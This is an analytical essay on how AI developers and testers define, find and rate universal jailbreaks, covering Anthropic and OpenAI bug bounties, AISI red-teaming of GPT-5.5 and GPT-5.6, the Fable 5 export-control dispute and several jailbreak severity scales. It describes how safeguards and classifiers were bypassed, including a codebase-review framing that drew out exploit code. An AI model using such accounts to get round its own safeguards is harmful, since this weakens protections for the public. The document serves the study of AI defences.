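Cunningham and colleagues report that no bounty jailbreak against the two-stage system answered all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. This leaves open whether one answered all eight with half that detail, the standard they used for the other systems.

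The production version had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query, and it refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so it doesn't share the prototype's problem of refusing too much. But its rate is based on one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, which isn't enough to show that it is more robust than the two-stage system. If the two were equally robust, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average (198,000 × 5/569,000), and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 48%, assuming that discoveries arrive at random at a steady rate.

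The same calculation works for universal jailbreaks. At the rate red teamers found them in the 2025 design, they would find 1.14 on average in 198,000 queries. A system as weak as that design would therefore have an e^(−1.14), or about 32%, chance of getting through this much red teaming without a universal jailbreak being found.

Other evidence favors the newer systems. Before the last two campaigns, Cunningham and colleagues gave red teamers sample questions with their rubrics, raised the maximum reward to $35,000, and shifted the money toward attacks that answered more questions. They also paid a bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail. These changes should have made universal jailbreaks easier to find or more rewarding. But they also replaced four of the eight questions at the same time, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the new ones were harder.

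### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's bounties have asked for a single prompt that works on every question. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which opened that July, invited researchers to break the safeguards of ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, meaning one prompt that got ten biology and chemistry questions answered in a new conversation with no earlier messages. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts.

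OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) followed in August with the same rewards and again had ten questions. This time the prompt had to get all ten answers without triggering OpenAI's moderation system, which made avoiding detection part of the definition of a universal jailbreak.

In April 2026 OpenAI cut the number of questions to five, all on biology. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) again offered $25,000 for one prompt that worked from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The program dropped the $10,000 prize for using several prompts, though OpenAI could still make smaller awards for partial success. The bounty covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

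OpenAI (2026) last changed the terms in July 2026, when it made the bounty a permanent private program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Entrants have to defeat a "predefined biosafety challenge", but the announcement doesn't include the number of questions. GPT-5.5 stayed in scope until July 27, and after that only GPT-5.6 counted.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both offered larger prizes for more general jailbreaks. OpenAI offered $15,000 more for getting the same ten answers with one prompt than with several. Anthropic's public challenge offered $10,000 more for a universal jailbreak than for passing all eight levels by any means.

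OpenAI requires applicants to its program to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which for GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. There are good reasons not to publish a working prompt for biological weapons, but an agreement this broad also stops successful entrants from saying how long the jailbreak took to find or how many questions it worked on. Anthropic published such figures for its bounties.

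### What outside testers found in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, contain more about universal jailbreaks that people found. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the one that took AISI six hours. It drew out prohibited content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long, multi-step tasks in which the model uses software tools. AISI has elsewhere used "universal" for jailbreaks that work across several categories of harmful request, but this result covers only cyber queries.

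OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response. AISI couldn't confirm that the final version worked, because OpenAI gave it a misconfigured version. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other external red-teaming campaigns. This is weaker evidence than a new attempt by AISI would have been, because OpenAI already knew about those jailbreaks.

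In the same system card's biology tests, persistent experts could get GPT-5.5 itself to give answers it should have refused, but a separate classifier caught the high-priority jailbreaks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines universal jailbreaks as those that work on many different prohibited requests without a redesign for each one. OpenAI says it worries less about jailbreaks for individual tasks because serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. It argues that if each turn needed its own jailbreak, performance would suffer and the effort required of the attacker would rise exponentially.

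The effort of jailbreaking every turn in a chain grows "exponentially" with the number of turns only if a single failure forces the attacker to start the whole chain again. Otherwise, if every turn takes the same effort to jailbreak, 100 turns take 100 times as much effort as one, which is linear growth. A failure may force a restart during an attack on a live network where the intruder has been detected. That is less plausible for someone looking for flaws in software on their own computer, who can save their progress.

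OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on a single A100 chip. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can each involve hundreds of interactions with software tools. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, and after OpenAI added further safeguards, it solved none.

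The 10% success rate is low for a universal jailbreak partly because each task gave the safeguards many chances to step in. Suppose a task takes 200 interactions, a single block ends it, and each interaction has the same independent chance of being blocked. To complete 12% of the tasks the model could otherwise solve (10.0 ÷ 83.0), the jailbreak would have to get each interaction past the safeguards about 98.9% of the time. On a test of single questions, the same jailbreak might have scored close to 100%. The independence assumption is crude, but it shows why success rates for questions and for long tasks aren't comparable.

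Human testers did better than the automated search. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours, and some of them worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also did not seem to lower the model's performance on public benchmarks of offensive cyber skills. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects further red teaming to find similar ones.

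AISI had information that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have. It could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and see in real time how the classifiers labeled each attempt. The "within hours" result is therefore weak evidence of how long an outsider would need. Four private red-teaming organizations, which tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, had similar access to the monitor's reasoning and the classifier labels. Their initial test of universality was looser, since an attack qualified if it produced prohibited output on "multiple examples". OpenAI then tried the qualifying attacks on longer cyber tasks.

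### The definitions side by side

The table gives the pass marks for these tests. An "unguarded model" is one without safeguards.

| Test | Requests | Same technique for all? | Share required | Answer required | Grader | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bounty, 2025 | 10, CBRN | One jailbreak | All 10 | Half the unguarded model's score | Language model with rubrics | $15,000 |
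| Anthropic automated test, 2025 | 10, chemical | One transformation | All 10 | 25% of the unguarded model's topics, at least two harmful | Language model with rubrics | None |
| Anthropic public challenge, 2025 | 8, chemical | One jailbreak, without major changes | All 8 | Enough detail in common with an unguarded model | Claude, then Anthropic's review | $20,000 |
| Anthropic next-generation bounties | 8, CBRN | One jailbreak | All 8 | Half the unguarded model's score | Language model with rubrics | $25,000 to $35,000 |
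| OpenAI bounty, ChatGPT agent, 2025 | 10, biology and chemistry | One prompt | All 10 | Successful answer from a clean chat | OpenAI | $25,000 |
| OpenAI bounty, GPT-5, 2025 | 10, biology and chemistry | One prompt | All 10 | The same, without triggering moderation | OpenAI | $25,000 |
| OpenAI bounty, GPT-5.5, 2026 | 5, biology | One prompt | All 5 | The same, without triggering moderation | OpenAI | $25,000, later $50,000 |
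| OpenAI bounty, GPT-5.6, 2026 | Predefined biosafety challenge | One universal jailbreak | The whole challenge | Not published | OpenAI | $50,000 |
| AISI on GPT-5.5, 2026 | OpenAI's set of malicious cyber queries | One jailbreak | No threshold given; it worked on all | Content that breaks OpenAI's policy | Not published | None |
| Private testers on GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cyber and biology | One attack | "Multiple examples" | Output that breaks policy under a rubric | Rubrics for each domain | Not a bounty |

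The same technique can count as universal under one definition and not another. For example, a technique might get nine of ten biology questions answered, each with 60% of the detail an unguarded model would give, but require a slightly different conversation for each question. It would fail Anthropic's 2025 bounty by one question. Yet nine out of ten is surely the "vast majority" that Sharma and colleagues' own definition requires, and that definition allows strategies as well as fixed prompts. The technique would fail OpenAI's bounties because it isn't a single prompt, but OpenAI's private testers could still have reported it as universal because it works on multiple examples.

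The list of questions can also decide the outcome. If the attacker turned the technique into a single prompt that still got nine of the ten questions answered, that prompt would fail a bounty that required all ten. If OpenAI picked five of those ten questions at random, the prompt would get a perfect score whenever the sample left out the failed question, which would happen half the time.

The one high-risk vulnerability in Cunningham and colleagues' production version got six or seven of the eight questions answered. Because it didn't get all eight, they could report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues use a threshold of 75%, which is six out of eight, so the FAR.AI tests would have counted the vulnerability as universal if the two groups graded answers in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues also restate the definition of a universal jailbreak as one that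 works on "a majority of target queries", which the vulnerability does.

### What it means when nobody finds one

When a search finds no universal jailbreaks, its length can be used to estimate a minimum for the average time needed to find one. If people like the bounty's participants find one every T hours on average, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours is e^(−4,720/T), which is below 5% when T is less than about 1,600 hours. The 2025 bounty is therefore good evidence that finding a universal jailbreak for the prototype took more than 1,600 hours of this kind of work on average. Ten people working full time would take about a month to put in that many hours. Red teamers attacked the production version for an estimated 1,736 hours, so the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 580 hours.

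These limits apply to the people who searched and the methods they used. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system with automated tools and a lot of effort, so the bounty results alone would have made the system look safer than it was. OpenAI's automated search for GPT-5.6 is a similar case, since AISI's experts found jailbreaks that completed long tasks, and found some of them in only hours.

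Finding no universal jailbreak also doesn't rule out narrower ones. In the 2025 bounty, participants got at least some of the questions answered, and in nine of their reports, seven or more were answered. Similarly, Anthropic's claim in June 2026 that testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 doesn't rule out techniques that work on part of a domain.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that its models have no universal jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its classifiers might not stop every one, but that those that got through would take far more effort to discover. OpenAI thinks that some probably exist for any model, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. By that standard, the most useful details a developer can publish are how many hours people searched, how skilled they were and what access they had. Finding none after 5,000 hours of work by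 experts who could see the classifier's labels is much stronger evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find than finding none after 50 hours of work by novices.

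## The view that added capability comes before breadth

A jailbreak that works on every request in a domain does little for an attacker who could get the same answers from a search engine, a hacking tool or another AI model. People who hold this view therefore look first at capability gain, meaning how much a jailbreak lets attackers do that their existing tools don't. They consider breadth second, because it only multiplies that gain.

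The many-answers view compares a jailbroken chatbot with one that refuses. A universal jailbreak then looks serious even if the chatbot is weak, because it unlocks everything the chatbot can provide. This view compares the jailbroken chatbot with the other models people can use. If anyone can download a better model and run it without safeguards, the same jailbreak looks harmless.

Developers have worked out the capability-first view mainly for cyberattacks. They published their scoring schemes after the dispute between Anthropic and the US government over Fable 5.

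### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to the company, the model underneath both can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the version for general use, came with classifiers meant to block requests that draw on those abilities. The less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead.

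Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* names this jailbreak as the trigger for the government's order. It was separate from the hacker's claim, which Anthropic had disputed just after the launch.

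The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government said little in public about its reasons. It cited national security, but Anthropic wrote that day that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had so far described the jailbreak to the company only verbally. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5 to ensure alignment across the US Government", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Bove (2026) paraphrased this in Fortune as alignment with US interests,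 which is not quite the same. Neither version describes the harm officials expected from the technique.

A more specific account from the government's side is second-hand. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Just Got Killed by Export Controls*, a web article citing Tom's Hardware, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had "refused" to fix the jailbreak before the controls were imposed. If that is right, officials may have been reacting to the company's response as much as to the jailbreak. Anthropic's timeline doesn't mention a refusal.

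On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier against Amazon's technique and promised the government more early access to its models and safeguards, along with faster warnings about significant jailbreaks. Officials could have accepted those measures while still believing the original bypass was dangerous, so lifting the controls doesn't settle who was right about its severity.

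### Anthropic's two arguments

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and that it gave attackers nothing new. These claims are independent. A bypass that gives attackers nothing new does no harm, however many targets it works on. Narrowness limits the harm only when a bypass does give them something new, and even then the harm may not be small.

There was little evidence that the technique was narrow. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws in it. A similar request could target other codebases, but Anthropic's statements don't report how well the technique worked on them.

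The claim that attackers gained nothing had more evidence behind it. On June 12 Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic later reported tests in which Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

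These results are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique. A less capable model may match Fable 5 on an easy flaw and fail on a hard one, so the tests also needed to cover difficult flaws. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparisons cover only the vulnerabilities in the report.

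Anthropic's description of the bypass is also somewhat at odds with its own rules. The company didn't mention exploit code in its first statement. It did in its later one, but still described the behavior as routine defensive work. Yet the list of cyber uses it published after restoring access classes exploit development as "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. Anthropic's position makes sense only if one judges the exploit by how much capability it adds, since Haiku 4.5 could write it too. Someone who judges it by type would say the safeguards let through something they were built to stop.

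Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic itself. The company ran the comparison with weaker models and reported how well the new classifier blocks the technique. It says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware also reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. But even if the safeguards are strong overall, one bypass could be serious.

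Outside evidence supports a different claim, that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release about the tests by Timm and colleagues, puts the cost of finding one with FAR.AI's method at more than $14,200, the amount already spent on an unsuccessful search. The tests counted only jailbreaks that cleared the 75% bar, so they would have missed a bypass that exposed only one dangerous ability.

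AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that limited jailbreaks in high-risk domains are still dangerous, and gives the Fable 5 shutdown as its example. The point is sound, but the example doesn't support it. The shutdown shows that a narrow jailbreak can provoke a drastic government response, but the two sides disagreed about whether this one could have helped an attacker.

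Anthropic's broader objection was that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would, if applied to every company, essentially stop the release of new frontier models, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks. This is a strong argument against a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall, but not against a rule that a narrow jailbreak justifies one only if it adds a lot of capability. The government never said publicly which rule it was applying.

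### Minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks

When it redeployed Fable 5, Anthropic sorted jailbreaks into three classes. A minor jailbreak unlocks requests in the safety margin, which are probably benign, and sometimes ambiguous requests beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviors. Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 as minor.

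The classes combine two scales. A narrow harmful jailbreak differs from a minor one in how dangerous the unlocked behavior is, while a universal jailbreak differs from a narrow harmful one in how many behaviors it unlocks. A jailbreak that opens up the whole safety margin and nothing beyond it therefore has no obvious place among the classes. It would be very broad, but its main effect would be to give honest users the help that the margin was denying them.

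There is also no separate class for a narrow jailbreak that unlocks something extremely dangerous. Anthropic says narrow harmful jailbreaks are typically of low to moderate severity because their narrowness limits the attacker. This repeats the breadth argument, and although "typically" allows for exceptions, the statement includes no criteria for recognizing them.

The boundary between minor and harmful depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block what it calls high-uplift vulnerability finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. It considers it low-risk to find flaws that other models or tools can already find, because defenders need to do this all the time.

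This line is hard for a classifier to enforce. A request to check some code is the same whether the code contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw only Mythos 5 could spot. The difference may appear only in the answer, and even then the classifier would have to judge what rival models could have found. Anthropic deals with this partly through the safety margin, which covers a large fraction of low-risk requests.

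### Anthropic's draft severity scale

The July post also contained a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

Capability gain measures how much more an attacker can do with one successful use of the jailbreak than with existing tools. The top score, 4, means that the jailbreak produces work at the level of a domain expert or significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Breadth measures how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the jailbreak works on. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

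The other two axes concern how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. Ease of weaponization is how easily an attacker could turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, with the maximum score if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

The draft separates expertise in hacking from expertise in prompting. A jailbreak that takes weeks of clever prompting but produces an exploit that impresses professional hackers scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. A one-line prompt that produces a beginner's tutorial gets the opposite scores.

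If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, whatever its breadth. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores determines the initial level.

The stopping rule may look like an exception, but it follows from treating danger as a product. Suppose the danger D of a jailbreak is

D = G × B × W × F,

where G is the gain from each successful use, B is the number of things it works on, W reflects how easy it is to use and F how easy it is to find. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

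log D = log G + log B + log W + log F.

Adding scores therefore makes sense if each score stands for a logarithm, and Anthropic does call its levels "logarithmic in spirit". On this reading, a breadth score of 0 means that B is 1, because log 1 = 0. The technique works on one thing, and the danger is whatever that one thing adds. But if the capability gain G is 0, the whole product is 0. No sum of finite scores can represent that, because log 0 has no finite value, so the scale needs a separate rule for zero capability gain.

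This also shows that capability gain has only limited priority. Once capability gain is above zero, a point of breadth adds as much to the total as a point of capability gain, so a jailbreak with a slight gain on many tasks can match one with a large gain on a single task.

Anthropic lets assessors correct for this by raising a jailbreak's rating above the level calculated from the total, but they can never lower it below that level. They can raise it if a specific output is severe enough to demand a response by itself, such as a hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. They can also raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak combines with other unresolved findings to create a materially greater risk.

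The appendix applies the scale to Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the Log4j logging library that became public in December 2021. The library was part of a huge number of products, and the flaw could let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic supposes that a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool can, and gives that jailbreak a serious rating. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the rating is CJS-0, because attackers can now find it with any scanner.

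Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. It welcomes the proposal as a sign that AI developers have learned what people who manage software vulnerabilities learned years ago. As the Log4Shell example shows, the comparison is imperfect because a jailbreak's rating can fall when another company releases a better model, even if the jailbroken model and its safeguards haven't changed. Someone has to keep rescoring old jailbreaks for the ratings to stay accurate.

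Anthropic plans to use the ratings to decide how quickly to act. For the most severe jailbreaks, it would begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems, so mitigation would start late, after the attacks had begun. The company has also opened a HackerOne program for reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

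### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Kumari reports that the framework is open to public comment until December 21. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

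The framework gives four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure how severe a jailbreak is. Ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely it is to cause harm. The severity and likelihood scores add up to a final rating from low to critical.

A capability scope of 0 means the jailbreak works for one specific action or target and nobody can adapt it to others. A score of 3 means the jailbreak, without being redesigned, gets the model to do work in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack, such as discovering vulnerabilities and writing malware.

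| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Cyber jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks |
| Zero for capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools; scoring stops at CJS-0 | Nothing beyond existing tools or models |
| Top score for capability gain | 4: expert-level output, or significant acceleration of experts, with severe consequences | 3: abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
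| Zero for breadth or scope | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on one action or target and can't be adapted |
| High score for breadth or scope | Works on many targets, tasks or attack types | 3: works across at least two unrelated categories |
| Final rating | Five levels; assessors can raise the calculated level | Low to critical |

Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar, but says it has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's. The two could still score the same jailbreak differently. A jailbreak that lets a model find serious flaws in thousands of programs, but not write malware, would probably get a high breadth score under Anthropic's document. It would not get the Forum's top score for scope, which requires a jailbreak to work in a second, unrelated category.

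The top scores for capability gain also use different standards. Anthropic compares the output with the work of human experts, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. A mediocre model that a jailbreak unlocks completely has all the abilities of its unguarded version, which is how Tom's Hardware describes a 3. If better models are freely available, the jailbreak also offers nothing new, which is a 0. The score would presumably be 0, since Tom's Hardware reports that a jailbreak with no advantage over other means has no meaning under the framework.

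An example on the Forum's scales shows why capability gain needs special treatment. The scores in this table are hypothetical.

| Jailbreak | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public prompt that produces attacks anyone can already buy | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Public prompt that slightly improves on existing tools | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Secret technique that finds one unknown critical flaw | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

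If the scores are simply added, the prompt that gives attackers nothing new scores more than twice as high as the technique that finds an unknown critical flaw. Excluding prompts with zero gain removes that prompt from the comparison, but the slightly useful prompt still scores 10.

Tom's Hardware reports that capability gain acts as a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. Taken literally, this would force all four scores to be equal, so the actual rule must be looser. If the rule is only that no other score can exceed capability gain, the slightly useful prompt drops from 10 to 4, the same as the secret technique. That would give capability gain much more priority than it has in Anthropic's draft.

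Other schemes leave out capability gain. 0DIN's formula, for example, scores a jailbreak's reach and output quality but doesn't account for what an attacker could have got elsewhere.

Neither Anthropic's draft nor the Forum's framework covers biological or chemical weapons. Capability gain is easier to measure in cybersecurity, because a tester can give the same code to several models and see which find the flaw. Nobody can safely check a jailbroken model's advice on nerve agents by having people follow it. The nearest equivalent is a trial like the one in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which scored weapons plans that people drafted with and without an unguarded model. Such a trial takes far longer than scanning code, so a developer couldn't run one for every reported jailbreak.

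The two domains also differ in whose capability gains matter most. Anthropic's biological safeguards are mainly meant to stop people with a basic technical education. Its cyber scale gives the highest score for capability gain to jailbreaks that speed up experts, and distinguishes them from a jailbreak that "only helps novices". That may undervalue a tool that lets thousands of beginners do what a few hundred professionals can already do, because there could be many more attacks even if no single attack were new.

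### When a jailbreak makes the answers worse

A jailbroken model may be less capable than the same model without safeguards. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Instructions for building a bomb are hard to grade, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology. They then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and checked whether the answers were right.

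They defined the tax as the share of the original accuracy that disappears when the jailbreak gets an answer:

τ = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without the jailbreak.

The tax excludes refusals, so it is separate from the attack success rate. Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions and found taxes as high as 92%. Jailbreaks that got past refusals about equally often could have very different taxes, so a ranking by attack success rate can put a nearly useless jailbreak next to a very effective one.

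The same formula gives taxes of 34% and 56% for the two jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude Opus 4. Those figures understate the loss, because the test was multiple choice and guessing alone would get some answers right. The jailbreaks removed 51% and 85% of the model's accuracy above guessing.

By contrast, the jailbreak tax was only 0.7% in OpenAI's CyberGym test of GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 didn't seem to reduce the model's ability either. These results show that a jailbreak can leave a very capable model with almost all of its ability. They don't show that the tax is falling over time, because the tests used different models and tasks from the earlier ones.

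Attackers can also choose among jailbreaks, so the lowest jailbreak tax among those that work is more informative than the average. If ten techniques get past a model's safeguards and nine of them ruin its answers, a competent attacker will use the tenth, and the average tax can make the model look safer than it is.

To connect the tax to capability gain, let C be the share of an attacker's tasks that the unguarded model can do and A the share that the best available alternative can do. With the jailbreak, the model does C(1 − τ). It beats the alternative only if

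C(1 − τ) > A, or τ < 1 − A/C.

Suppose the unguarded model can do 80% of the tasks and a freely available model can do 60%. Any jailbreak tax above 25% makes the jailbroken model worse than the free one. With a 30% tax, for example, it would do only 56% of the tasks. Such a jailbreak could work on every request in the domain and still give the attacker no capability gain on average.

The average can hide exceptions. The jailbroken model might complete fewer tasks overall but still complete a few that the free model can't, and those may be the ones an attacker cares about.

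### Which tools count as already available

This approach depends on the baseline, and people can disagree about which existing tools belong in it. In June, Anthropic compared Fable 5 with models that, by its account, needed no bypass to find the vulnerabilities. That standard is demanding and sensible, because if models that also had to be jailbroken counted as existing tools, the weakest safeguards in the industry would lower the ratings of jailbreaks across the industry. Other developers could point to the cheap universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and argue that jailbreaks of their own models added nothing.

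A yes-or-no comparison also leaves out cost. Suppose a weaker model finds a type of flaw in 2% of its attempts and a jailbroken model finds it in 50%. Both can find it, but the weaker model needs 50 attempts on average and the jailbroken one needs two. At $10 an attempt, finding one such flaw in each of 1,000 programs would cost $500,000 with the weaker model and $20,000 with the jailbroken one. Anthropic reported that other models could reproduce Fable 5's findings, but did not report how many attempts they needed.

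The baseline rises as models improve, and the Forum accepts that a zero given in 2026 may not mean the same thing in 2028. A moving baseline is reasonable for deciding what to fix first, since blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere mostly inconveniences defenders. But it makes the ratings a poor guide to overall danger. If every developer released a model that could find critical vulnerabilities on request, no jailbreak for finding them would have any capability gain, even though the world would be more dangerous.

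Developers also choose the baseline for their own products. Anthropic had good reason to want the June bypass to look minor, and it chose the comparison models itself. Its promise to let the government test its safeguards before release could help, provided that the testers also choose the tools used for comparison.

### A narrow jailbreak that finds one critical vulnerability

A jailbreak that works on only one program could still let an attacker take over millions of servers. The program might run on all of them, and the model might find a flaw in it that no other tool could have found.

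Judged only by the range of requests it works on, this jailbreak is close to harmless. Under Anthropic's three classes, it would be a narrow harmful jailbreak, which is typically of low to moderate severity. On the draft severity scale it scores 0 for breadth, but its high capability gain keeps it above CJS-0, and an assessor could raise it to critical because of the output. The Forum's scope score would also be 0. According to Tom's Hardware, however, the Forum stresses that a zero is no reason to ignore a jailbreak, and leaves such cases to ordinary policies and the standard ratings for security flaws.

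Capability gain describes this danger better than breadth does. The breadth score counts the tasks on which a technique works, not the computers that one successful task puts at risk. An attacker who knows of a single flaw in a popular program can use it against many victims. At that point, only a fix to the program can protect them, even if the jailbreak is stopped.

The attacker would still have to turn the flaw into a working attack and avoid detection. A skilled hacker may be able to do this alone, but a beginner would probably need more help from the model, which a jailbreak this narrow wouldn't provide.

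The case is easy to judge because the flaw is already known, but a developer who receives a new jailbreak usually knows only what it did in the reporter's tests. If the reporter tried it on a program with minor flaws, the output will look unimportant, and nobody will have a reason to raise the rating. This is the main weakness of judging a technique by what it has produced so far, and it also applies to the Amazon report.

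Breadth matters a great deal before anyone knows what an attacker will find with a jailbreak. Suppose an attacker using a jailbreak has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding, in any one program, a critical flaw that no other tool could find. If the jailbreak works on 5,000 programs, the attacker has about a 99% chance of finding at least one such flaw (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰), assuming the programs are independent. A developer who waits for a critical output before treating the broad jailbreak as critical may learn of the flaw only after an attacker has used it.

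## The view that reach across models matters most

An attacker can choose among many companies' models, so testing a jailbreak on one of them doesn't fully measure the danger. 0DIN and FAR.AI draw different conclusions from this. 0DIN, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks, rates a technique as more serious if it works on several companies' models. FAR.AI argues that attackers will use whichever capable model is easiest to break, in which case their technique doesn't have to work on any other.

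### Scoring a jailbreak by the vendors it affects

A technique that works on five companies' models exposes the customers of all five, and each company has to fix it separately. Suppose each company has an 80% chance of blocking it within a month, independently of the others. The chance that all five block it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so there is about a 67% chance that it still works on at least one company's model after a month. If only one company's model is vulnerable, that chance is 20%.

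0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* builds this kind of reach into a score from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3S + 0.3F)

V is the share of vendors whose models the technique works on, and M is the share of models it works on. S is the share of test topics it works on, which include nerve agents, anthrax and copyrighted text. F is the average quality of the output, from 0 to 1. Vendors count for more than models, presumably because two models from one company share many defenses.

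0DIN gives the example of a jailbreak that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with an output quality of 80%. The vendors contribute 1.5 points to its score (10 × 0.25 × 0.6), the models 1.05, the subjects 2 and the output quality 2.4, for a total of 6.95.

Now take a jailbreak that produces perfect output but works on only one model from one vendor, and that nobody can adapt to other subjects. V is 1/5 and M is 1/10. S is 0, because 0DIN gives no credit for the one subject if the technique can't move to others:

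10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1) = 3.65

(0DIN now divides by up to 31 models instead of 10, which would lower this score to about 3.55.)

This ranking is a poor fit for catastrophic risk. Suppose the one vulnerable model is the most capable on the market, and the jailbreak gets it to answer every question about biological weapons. OpenAI's biology bounty might pay its top reward for that, and a person planning an attack would get all the help the model could give. Because the jailbreak doesn't work for requests about drugs or copyrighted books, it would still score 3.65, the same as a jailbreak that only got an obsolete model to recite *Harry Potter* perfectly.

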